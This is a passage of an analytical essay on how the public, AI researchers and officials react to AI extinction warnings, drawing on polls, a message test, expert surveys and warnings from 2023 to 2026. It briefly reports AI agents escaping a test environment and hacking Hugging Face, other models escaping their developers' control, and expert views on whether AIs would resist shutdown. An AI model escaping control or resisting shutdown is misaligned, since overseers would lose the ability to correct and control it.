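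| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable enough, or not sentient | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

Few people in the survey said that extinction by AI was absurd, which is the reaction that opponents of plain speaking fear. The 23% who wrote that AI would not cause extinction were only about 7% of everyone surveyed, including those who agreed with the CAIS statement. But that statement is a mild test because it describes reducing the risk as a priority without giving odds, and "Everyone will die" might have drawn more ridicule.

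Many of those who thought other problems mattered more objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. The organisers presumably included these examples to convey the scale of the danger, but some readers disagreed because of them. Rethink Priorities notes that such people might still support action on AI. A speaker who wants their support could say that AI may kill everyone without ranking it against other problems. Younger dissenters were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% against 28%), and climate change came up especially often.

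The people who answered "not yet" mostly seemed to think that if AI could not cause extinction in 2023, nobody had to worry about it that year. One could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. Another remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later", which is an example of the false-alarm problem. The remark about Siri is weaker now because it depended on what AI could do at the time, but people who put climate change first could give the same answer today.

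### From 2023 to the autumn of 2026

The CAIS statement does not seem to have made Americans more worried for long, and concern seems to have fallen in the period when extinction warnings first reached a wide public. When YouGov (2023) repeated its question about the end of the human race in November 2023, six months after the statement, 43% were very or somewhat concerned, slightly fewer than in April. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a figure of 36% from a survey of 1,110 adults a year later.

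The warnings appeared to have more effect in Britain than in the United States. In 2016, only 5% of Britons picked robots or AI when asked to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports a sudden rise in the year of ChatGPT and the CAIS statement. Timing may explain the difference between the countries. The British series began years before ChatGPT, whereas the American one began several months after its release and a few days after Yudkowsky's article in TIME, so it may have missed the largest jump. The British rise can't show whether people were reacting to the warnings or to ChatGPT.

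Familiarity with AI does not seem to reassure people either. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools had at least some concern about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs reports that in the later survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. Using AI may show people how capable it is, or people who find it impressive may be more likely both to use it and to fear it.

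SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News. In the survey, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would escape human control. In 2023 the figure for a similar question was 44%. Yet 85% of the chatbot users in the 2025 survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

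Several pollsters asked about AI in the weeks after Coxon resigned in September 2026 and Amodei called for a slowdown. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity, 17% were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% saw very little risk or none. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". YouGov used the much stronger wording that AI "will cause the end of the human race", so the rise from its 46% to Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't mean that alarm grew by more than half.

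Better evidence comes from a pollster repeating its own question. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% of liberals in 2023 to 61% in 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry in the week of the September warnings.

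Quinnipiac University also repeated a question about whether AI will do more good or harm in people's daily lives. In September 2026, 53% expected more harm, about the same as in March. A hundred million views of Coxon's post, followed by weeks of news coverage, had hardly affected how people expected AI to change their own lives. They may see extinction as separate from daily life, or those whom the warnings frightened may already have been pessimistic.

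### Party lines

YouGov's figures fit the prediction that belief in the risk will become more partisan as the warnings spread. In 2023 conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals, but in 2026 liberals were more concerned by 17 points. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

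The political gap is smaller on what AI could do than on how much it troubles people. Landymore reports that in the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. The two groups were equally likely to be almost certain of this. Clearer Thinking compared 16 concerns about AI and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern.

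The warnings may not have caused the partisan division. President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and many people adopt the views of politicians they support. His position could explain why Republican worry stayed flat, even if nobody reacted badly to a warning. Despite the division, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports concern in both parties in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In that poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

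### More fear, but no more support for a pause

So far, polls give little sign that greater public fear increases support for halting AI development. In April 2023, when Rethink Priorities asked about a pause on some kinds of AI research, 51% were in favour and 25% against. YouGov had found 58% to 61% in favour that month. Rethink Priorities attributed the difference partly to its more neutral wording, which said that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than a thousand, had called for a pause, and mentioned that others disagreed. In September 2026, 48% of people in the Politico poll agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause in its development, Landymore reports. The questions differ, but if fear of extinction strongly increased support for a pause, the later figure should be well above the earlier ones.

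Most people seem to want AI to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found this in September 2026, and most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac University offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. An 86% majority would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed progress.

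A proposal to stop only the most dangerous kind of AI may win more support than a general pause. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a late October survey in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Opposing superintelligence is also closer to MIRI's position than supporting a general pause. Most respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said that neither the Trump administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

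People can distrust the AI industry and still believe its warnings. Quinnipiac University found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but in the Politico poll only 26% thought that these leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt, a common accusation among critics.

All these answers came from people a pollster had just asked about AI, so they are weak evidence of its salience, meaning how high it ranks among the problems people think important. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, an organisation that wants more public engagement with AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below unemployment, war, mental health and climate change in importance, Trippenbach and colleagues report. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing a voter poll by the magazine The Argument, worried that it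 would take "a crisis" to change the issue's salience.

### The message test

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings would move the public to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

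They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A participant sees a few messages at a time and picks the most compelling and the least compelling. In this test each person answered 15 questions with four randomly chosen messages in each. That makes 60 places for 18 messages, so each message appeared about 3.3 times per person, or about 3,540 times in the whole survey. A message's score rises when people pick it as most compelling and falls when they pick it as least compelling. The simplest way to calculate the score is to subtract the second share from the first, as in this table of invented results:

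| Message | Times shown | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,540 | 1,240 (35%) | 530 (15%) | +20 |
| B | 3,540 | 885 (25%) | 885 (25%) | 0 |
| C | 3,540 | 530 (15%) | 1,240 (35%) | −20 |

The method has the advantage of forcing people to choose between messages. If they had rated each message from 1 to 5, many would have given most of them a 4 or a 5, and the messages would have been hard to rank.

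Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, which scored most consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues call it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" in their summary, but their detailed results show it last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

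Part of the ranking depends on individual sentences. One of the three messages on mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score. The other two averaged about zero. The existential-risk theme also had only three messages, which can't represent every way of warning about extinction, let alone a speech or book with room to explain the danger.

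Messages about weapons of mass destruction had middling results, even though they are also about mass death. If people simply turned away from reminders of death, as Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, both themes should have done badly. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine how a weapon would kill them, or the difference may again be due to a few sentences.

### What a low rank means

The scores in a MaxDiff test show how compelling people found each message compared with the others, but not whether it would persuade them. In every question, respondents pick one message as most compelling and one as least compelling, so the scores across all 18 messages must average zero. Some messages will therefore score below zero even if all of them would persuade people.

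Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition on AI without seeing any message. The table shows three imaginary cases that would produce the same ranking, assuming people find a message more compelling the more it moves them.

| | Sign after the jobs message | Sign after the extinction message | Effect of the extinction message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 30% | 20% | It doubles the number of signatures |
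| Case 2 | 12% | 10% | None |
| Case 3 | 12% | 5% | It backfires and halves the number |

To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed a control group that saw no message and a petition for people to sign or ignore. Without them, a campaign with room for one slogan can use the test to choose which to try first, but not to learn whether warnings of extinction are useless or harmful. Trippenbach and colleagues write that such warnings "fail to mobilize concern or action", which their test cannot show.

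The test also measured what people found compelling, which may not be what would get them to act. In focus groups run by the same researchers, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-ranked theme could therefore lead more people to retrain than to write to Congress.

All four authors work for organisations with an interest in public opinion or policy: Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala at the Seismic Foundation, Jai Bhambra at the campaign agency Blue State, and Rowan Emslie at the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They have a professional interest in showing that campaigns need carefully chosen messages. But they fear extinction themselves, so they did not set out to discredit warnings about it. Their result should carry more weight than the same finding from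 an AI company.

### Shopping for messages

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team and now runs an AI education company, objects to this kind of research. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he writes that he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He worries that organisations survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. He cites a large study by "a UK group" in which the extinction message largely failed, messages about warfare and the environment did better, and messages about job loss and harm to children moved people to act. Neither warfare in general nor the environment was a theme in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, so he may have had other research in mind.

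Ng takes all these problems seriously but thinks campaigners exaggerate them. He says data centres do much less environmental damage than the public believes, and that companies which hired too many people during the pandemic now blame AI for layoffs. He compares the campaigns to the oil industry's efforts to make people afraid of nuclear power. He says those efforts held back nuclear plants and led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. The comparison may be a fair warning about the harm exaggerated fear can do, even if fear of AI is not exaggerated.

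The newsletter Ben's Bites summarises an earlier, similar attack by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt on two groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory. The groups had tested which wordings best convinced different audiences that AI would cause extinction. They found, for instance, that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. Ng's charge is more serious. These groups varied the wording of a warning they believed, while Ng thinks campaigners change the subject when a warning fails.

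Trippenbach and colleagues do not reply to Ng, but their article contains a defence. Campaigners did not invent these worries, since 57% of people in the five-country survey were already concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. After a teenager's suicide, legislators might also require companies to test chatbots before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability for harm and protect whistleblowers, and the same rules would help against a catastrophe. Concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy similarly merged into "the environment", which governments now treat as one policy area.

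This answers the charge of dishonesty as long as campaigners believe what they say about jobs and children, and want the laws they ask for. It is less convincing as a strategy. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign about chatbots might end with age limits and content warnings, which would calm the public and do nothing about the risk of extinction. Opponents could also dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

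Ng's letter also shows how campaigners can lose credibility by changing the subject. He wrote that he considers whether campaigners' positions are consistent or whether they are "just promoting whatever concerns they think will sway the public". By that standard, someone who has warned of extinction for years deserves to be taken more seriously than someone who has moved on to water use. Ng remains unconvinced by both, but other listeners may apply the same test and be easier to persuade.

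### Whether 2026 has changed the ranking

As late as November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk. They cited Google Trends data, which they called "illustrative but limited", as showing that very few people searched for "AI extinction", even after the CAIS statement, the open letter calling for a pause and the British AI summit. Google Trends shows how popular a search is relative to the highest point on the chart, not how many people made it, so steady interest can look negligible beside one large spike. Someone who has just read that AI may kill everyone might also search for the speaker's name instead, or not search at all.

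In the same month as the message test, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Many participants must therefore have believed in the danger, even though they showed little interest in the slogans and preferred a message about jobs. They may have thought they could do nothing about extinction, or learned nothing from slogans they already agreed with.

Since then, extinction has become easier to imagine. Forlini thinks Coxon's post spread so far partly because OpenAI's AI agents had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, warnings of extinction were less effective because there was no such example. If they were right, the same messages should do better now.

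In the October 2026 poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. But people didn't have to choose between the two, and "human control" is a much milder phrase than "extinction". When Quinnipiac University made people choose which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own.

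The claim that concern is not growing is therefore out of date, but the ranking may still hold. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with the same 18 messages. They would also need a control group, because the scores are relative and extinction could come last again even if the warnings now moved far more people than in 2025.

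## How researchers and officials receive the warnings

AI researchers and public officials can do more about these warnings than other people who hear them, because researchers can change what they build and legislators can change what companies are allowed to build. Much of the worry about sounding absurd therefore concerns these two audiences.

### What AI experts know about the argument

Field wanted to know why experts disagree so widely about the danger. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and about 9% were AI safety researchers. He had reached most of the safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that also funded his survey. As he acknowledges, people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply,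 so his percentages are a rough guide to the profession at best.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average answers to five of them.

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
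| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, which holds that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. It is a central step in the argument that a superhuman AI would be dangerous, yet 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Of those who knew about scalable oversight, which means supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always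 turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, not because they have read it and disagree. An expert who scoffs at "AI will kill us all" may have seen the conclusion in a film without hearing the reasons for it. But familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion (a correlation of −0.23), and the safety researchers, ten people at most, could account for much of that. They know the vocabulary from their work, and their average answers differ so much from everyone else's that being a safety researcher has a correlation of about −0.4 with calling the risks overstated. People who worry about AI are also more likely to read about the danger, so the concern may have come before the knowledge.

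The table gives another reason to doubt that ignorance is the main problem. Academics and engineers were nearly as likely as safety researchers to expect advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Most of them barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but they accepted the idea behind it. They disagreed with safety researchers much more about whether people could switch such an AI off. Someone trying to convince a machine-learning researcher might therefore do better to explain how the off switch could fail than why an AI would want to survive.

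### Four texts and very few readers

Field also tested how experts respond to different warnings. He gave each person one of four texts at random and repeated the nine statements afterwards:

- *Myths and Moonshine* by Stuart Russell, which summarises the fears about alignment
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, an older warning that concentrates on other technologies
- *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future
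- an article from the magazine WIRED on blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison

Readers found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing. On average, they became slightly more concerned about catastrophic risks, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance. The emotional scenario changed their concern about as much as the WIRED article did. Field thinks these small effects may reflect firmly held worldviews, in which AI is either a tool that people control or an agent they can't control.

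A simpler explanation is that the test was too small. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text. Even if their answers were fairly stable from one minute to the next, one text would have had to move its readers nearly half a point more than another for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments moved the public by about a quarter of a point on a similar scale, so Field would probably have missed an effect of that size. People who have just answered a question may also want to appear consistent when they see it again.

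The preference for Russell is weak evidence that experts like a sober tone. His text differed from Aschenbrenner's in author, argument and subject as well as vividness, and readers can find a text convincing because it repeats what they already think. The written comments are better evidence of what annoys experts. One reader saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected to extending a trend line into the future, and one pointed out that the same reasoning would predict transistors smaller than physics allows. These readers objected to the quality of the evidence, which a speaker could improve without softening the warning.

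### Researchers' estimates since 2023

The best-known figures on expert opinion come from an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) called it the largest survey of its kind. The 1,321 people who answered one version of the question gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, for extinction or similar disempowerment from AI.

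Newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections from other researchers, who considered the framing alarmist and were suspicious of the funding of AI Impacts, which ran the survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it randomly gave people one of three versions of the question, and that the median was 5% or 10% for each. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from one odd phrase, but it can't rule out a bias that all three versions shared, or that worried people were keener to take part. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the study, that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But the organisers didn't know how worried the people who never replied were, so they couldn't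 check whether worry affected who took part.

The survey is now three years old, and researchers' views were already changing quickly when it was conducted. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than respondents had estimated in 2022. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

In the summer of 2024, a University College London survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the survey "suggests not". According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks. The survey's organisers complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out the range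 of views in the field.

The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked for a number, and still answer "misinformation" when asked what worries them most. The same thing happened when pollsters asked the British public to name causes of extinction without giving them a list. The London survey shows that extinction was not the first worry that came to mind for most researchers in 2024, but it can't show that they thought it impossible.

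The mood seems to have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Sandle concludes that unease is no longer confined to a small group of campaigners. The survey doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is, because they can want a slowdown for other reasons, such as hacking or unemployment. It also can't separate the effect of the September warnings from the effect of seeing the technology improve at first hand.

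### What expert critics object to

Many experts object less to the idea that AI is dangerous than to the way people talk about the danger. One complaint, which Bareis and colleagues made about the academic literature, is that nobody can test the claims. Most of the scenarios depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one, and so on. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) partly agrees with the critics, arguing that there are not even clear frameworks for thinking about how this would turn out. But he also writes that the idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, and that AI's abilities in programming, mathematics and research now make it plausible. Nobody can test extinction in advance, but a speaker can give experts something to check by naming steps on the way to it that researchers can test, such as whether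 AIs resist being shut down or can do the work of the people who build them.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Sergiu Klainerman (2026), a mathematician known for his work on black holes, calls predictions that AGI will soon kill us all "irresponsible". He wants people to separate serious concerns from sweeping predictions made with "unwarranted certainty". He argues that existing systems improve parts of themselves within limits that humans set, which is far from a process that keeps itself going. He points out that biologists have spent seventy years making the components of life without assembling a living cell.

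This criticism is fair to anyone who says that everyone will certainly die soon, but many people who warn about AI make a weaker claim. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the near future. Klainerman's argument about self-improvement doesn't refute that claim, because humans and AIs working together could also build something they can't control. His own view is also hard to test, because he accepts that many of the recent AI-generated proofs are correct but says they don't show that AI can invent new concepts, and he doesn't specify what achievement would.

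Klainerman also sees religious overtones in the warnings. He says people in the field treat superintelligence both as a "Holy Grail" and as "a cool doomsday scenario to scare all of us with", and he expects the latest warnings to produce an "intensely vocal and moralizing" movement. He adds that claiming consciousness will simply "emerge" in a machine is not so different from invoking the hand of God. The resemblance to religion may explain why some scientists dislike the warnings, but it doesn't show whether they are true. A nuclear war would also resemble the end of the world in scripture. Klainerman's objection about consciousness is stronger against warnings of digital hell, where machine consciousness matters, than against warnings of extinction, since an AI could take control of factories and weapons without feeling anything.

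### The charge that doom is marketing

The most damaging accusation is that companies talk about doom to advertise their products, because an AI that could end the world must be very powerful. Klainerman finds it paradoxical that some of the "most aggressive pursuers of the technology" signed the CAIS statement. In 2026 Scientific American quoted the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's evidence was that AI was writing more of the company's code. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that this showed a helpful tool and no "great leap".

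Researchers suspected the motives behind extreme claims about AI before ChatGPT was released. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars from computing, the social sciences and the humanities in summer 2020. Almost all blamed exaggerated stories about AI, whether of salvation or of ruin, on journalists, science-fiction writers and technology companies seeking attention they could turn into money. One scientist called talk of doomed humans and lost jobs "very annoying if you work in the field" and "absolute nonsense", because AI could do only narrow tasks. That reason is less convincing now, but the suspicion about motives doesn't depend on it.

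One reply to the claim that these warnings are advertising is that people advertising a product would be unlikely to ask the government to restrict it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI could advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. Signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Using such tools to slow the research could cost their employers a great deal of money.

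The statement is not conclusive, however. It asks only for tools that might be used later, and on every company at once, so the signers gave up little. It also says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might appeal to investors. Warnings from people with no AI to sell are better evidence against the charge. Yudkowsky, for example, wants to shut the industry down, so he is unlikely to be promoting it. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it. The charge gives listeners a reason to discount what a chief executive says about the danger and to look for sources without a stake in the answer.

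### Officials

There is less public evidence on what officials think, and little of it concerns extinction. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another 504 in May and June 2023, after the release. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%.

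Yet officials' expectations of AI's effects had not detectably changed. Across both years combined, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 56% a greater chance of war between major powers. Support for specific policies, such as stronger antitrust rules, did not detectably change either. Officials seem to have become more supportive of regulation in general without coming to expect more harm or settling on particular policies, perhaps because politicians now needed a position on AI.

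The surveys can't show what extinction warnings contributed. None of the reported questions was about extinction, and the CAIS statement came out during the second wave, so some officials answered before it and others after. The two waves also had different respondents. Fifty-four percent of the officials did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, which may be the most useful finding for anyone who wants to brief them.

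A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, reached people closer to national power. Nearly half had worked in the Department of Defense and a third in the Executive Office of the President. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the likelihood of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the cut-off they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI, so most apparently thought the risk had already reached the limit of what they would accept. A catastrophe need not mean extinction, and the respondents were specialists, 93% of whom had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Still, they were unlikely to dismiss a warning out of hand. One predicted that safety would "continue to occupy a back seat", which suggests that officials can believe in the danger and still expect their government to press ahead.

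IST began collecting responses on 30 April 2026 and finished before the incidents in which advanced models escaped their developers' control. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, the journalist Thompson (2026) writes that dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere called for new safety rules after Coxon's resignation that September. Calling for rules in public commits a politician to more than answering anonymously does, but to much less than voting does.

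The most direct accounts of how legislators react come from the advocates who brief them, such as Soares in Washington and the campaign group ControlAI in Britain. These advocates meet politicians who have agreed to see them, and a politician may nod out of courtesy. The advocates also have reason to report their successes, which encourage supporters and donors. Their accounts are good evidence that some legislators will listen to talk of extinction. To learn how many will act on it, researchers would have to follow everyone the advocates approached, including those who declined to meet, and check what they later signed, said or voted for.

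### Why the same words affect people differently

Experts and newcomers start with different knowledge. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, then learns of evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The newcomer should raise the estimate to about 9.5%. A researcher who learned of the same evidence years ago has already taken it into account and has no reason to change their estimate. This could explain why no self-described expert at the Harvard event raised their estimate, even if they were all open-minded.

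Experts are also more likely to know the counterarguments. A newcomer who hears that an AI would resist being switched off may be alarmed and have no reply. An engineer may immediately think of ways to prevent it, and the speaker will then need to explain why those could fail. But AI experts do not necessarily know this argument well, as Field's respondents showed. Some will have a good objection, and others will reject a version that nobody serious defends. A speaker can find out which by asking them to state the argument.

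Experts also tend to see AI as a whole more favourably than the public does. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) had 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public judge short scenarios about what AI might do. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a scenario's overall value. Two people could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree on whether the danger is worth it. Experts may judge better because they know more, or they may have entered the field because they already liked AI. Brauner and colleagues cite research on nanotechnology which found that such gaps came partly from values, so more information alone would not close them.

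A researcher who repeats an extinction warning risks their professional reputation. Colleagues may think them naive, and the warning implies that the work they share could be a terrible mistake. A newcomer who tells friends about an alarming talk risks much less. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge", which makes it safer for the next researcher to speak. Many officials know as little about AI as any newcomer, but like researchers they have reputations to protect.

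## Warnings that reached a mass audience, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, people laughed when a reporter read an extinction warning aloud at a White House briefing. In September 2026, a similar warning from a little-known 27-year-old researcher prompted senators from both parties to call for new laws. The CAIS statement and a bestselling book came out between the two. The four warnings differed in their wording, their backers and the public mood at the time, so comparing them gives some idea of what makes a warning spread.

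### The TIME article

Yudkowsky's article appeared on 29 March 2023, a week after the open letter that called for a six-month pause. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. To enforce it, he wrote, countries should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted the article's line about everyone on Earth dying to the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. She joked about his delivery, then said the administration already had a process for dealing with AI's risks.

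People who advise against plain speaking fear this kind of laughter. But Doocy's deadpan question invited it, and reporters' reactions are a poor guide to the public's. Within days, nearly half of Americans polled by YouGov said they were at least somewhat concerned about the same danger.

Critics found Yudkowsky's remedy easier to attack than his prediction. He had also written that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Some readers thought he was inciting violence, although he meant that states should enforce a treaty. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten later used the passage to argue that fear of being caught would deter governments from hiding data centres. Readers who are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone will think a small risk of a war that leaves survivors is worth taking, but those who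 put the danger at 1% will think he would risk nuclear war over a remote possibility.

### The CAIS statement in the news

Two months later the CAIS statement made front pages in several countries. It included no timetable or remedy, and its signatories were much better known. When reporters asked Jean-Pierre about it, she would not say whether the president thought AI could cause extinction, but she answered seriously that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that its risks had to be reduced. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told the public that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. About a week later he announced the AI Safety Summit.

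A private meeting may have done as much as the statement to bring about the summit. Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the statement came out, and the joint account of that meeting already listed existential threats among AI's risks. The three executives then signed the statement. The warning was milder in the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at the summit, which refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and does not mention extinction.

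### The book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. A non-fiction book can usually do that by selling several thousand copies in a week, so this suggests keen interest among book buyers but not a mass readership. Many more people will have seen the title in reviews and interviews than read the book.

Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. David Shariatmadari, in the *Guardian*, praised the clarity of the argument but found its conclusions hard to swallow. Jacob Aron, in *New Scientist*, thought the reasoning attractive on the surface but fatally flawed. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared reading the book to being locked in a room with annoying students who are trying mushrooms for the first time. Adam Becker's review in *The Atlantic* was titled *The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying*. A more cautious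 title might have prevented some criticism of the argument, like Aron's, but probably not complaints like Marche's, which was largely about the book's tone.

The book gave Soares and Yudkowsky a reason to appear in places where they had been ignored, and Soares was still speaking about it at Harvard six months later. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed it. The institute had been campaigning for years and did not need the book to prompt the statement, so the timing is weak evidence that the book widened the Overton window.

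### Jacob Coxon's resignation

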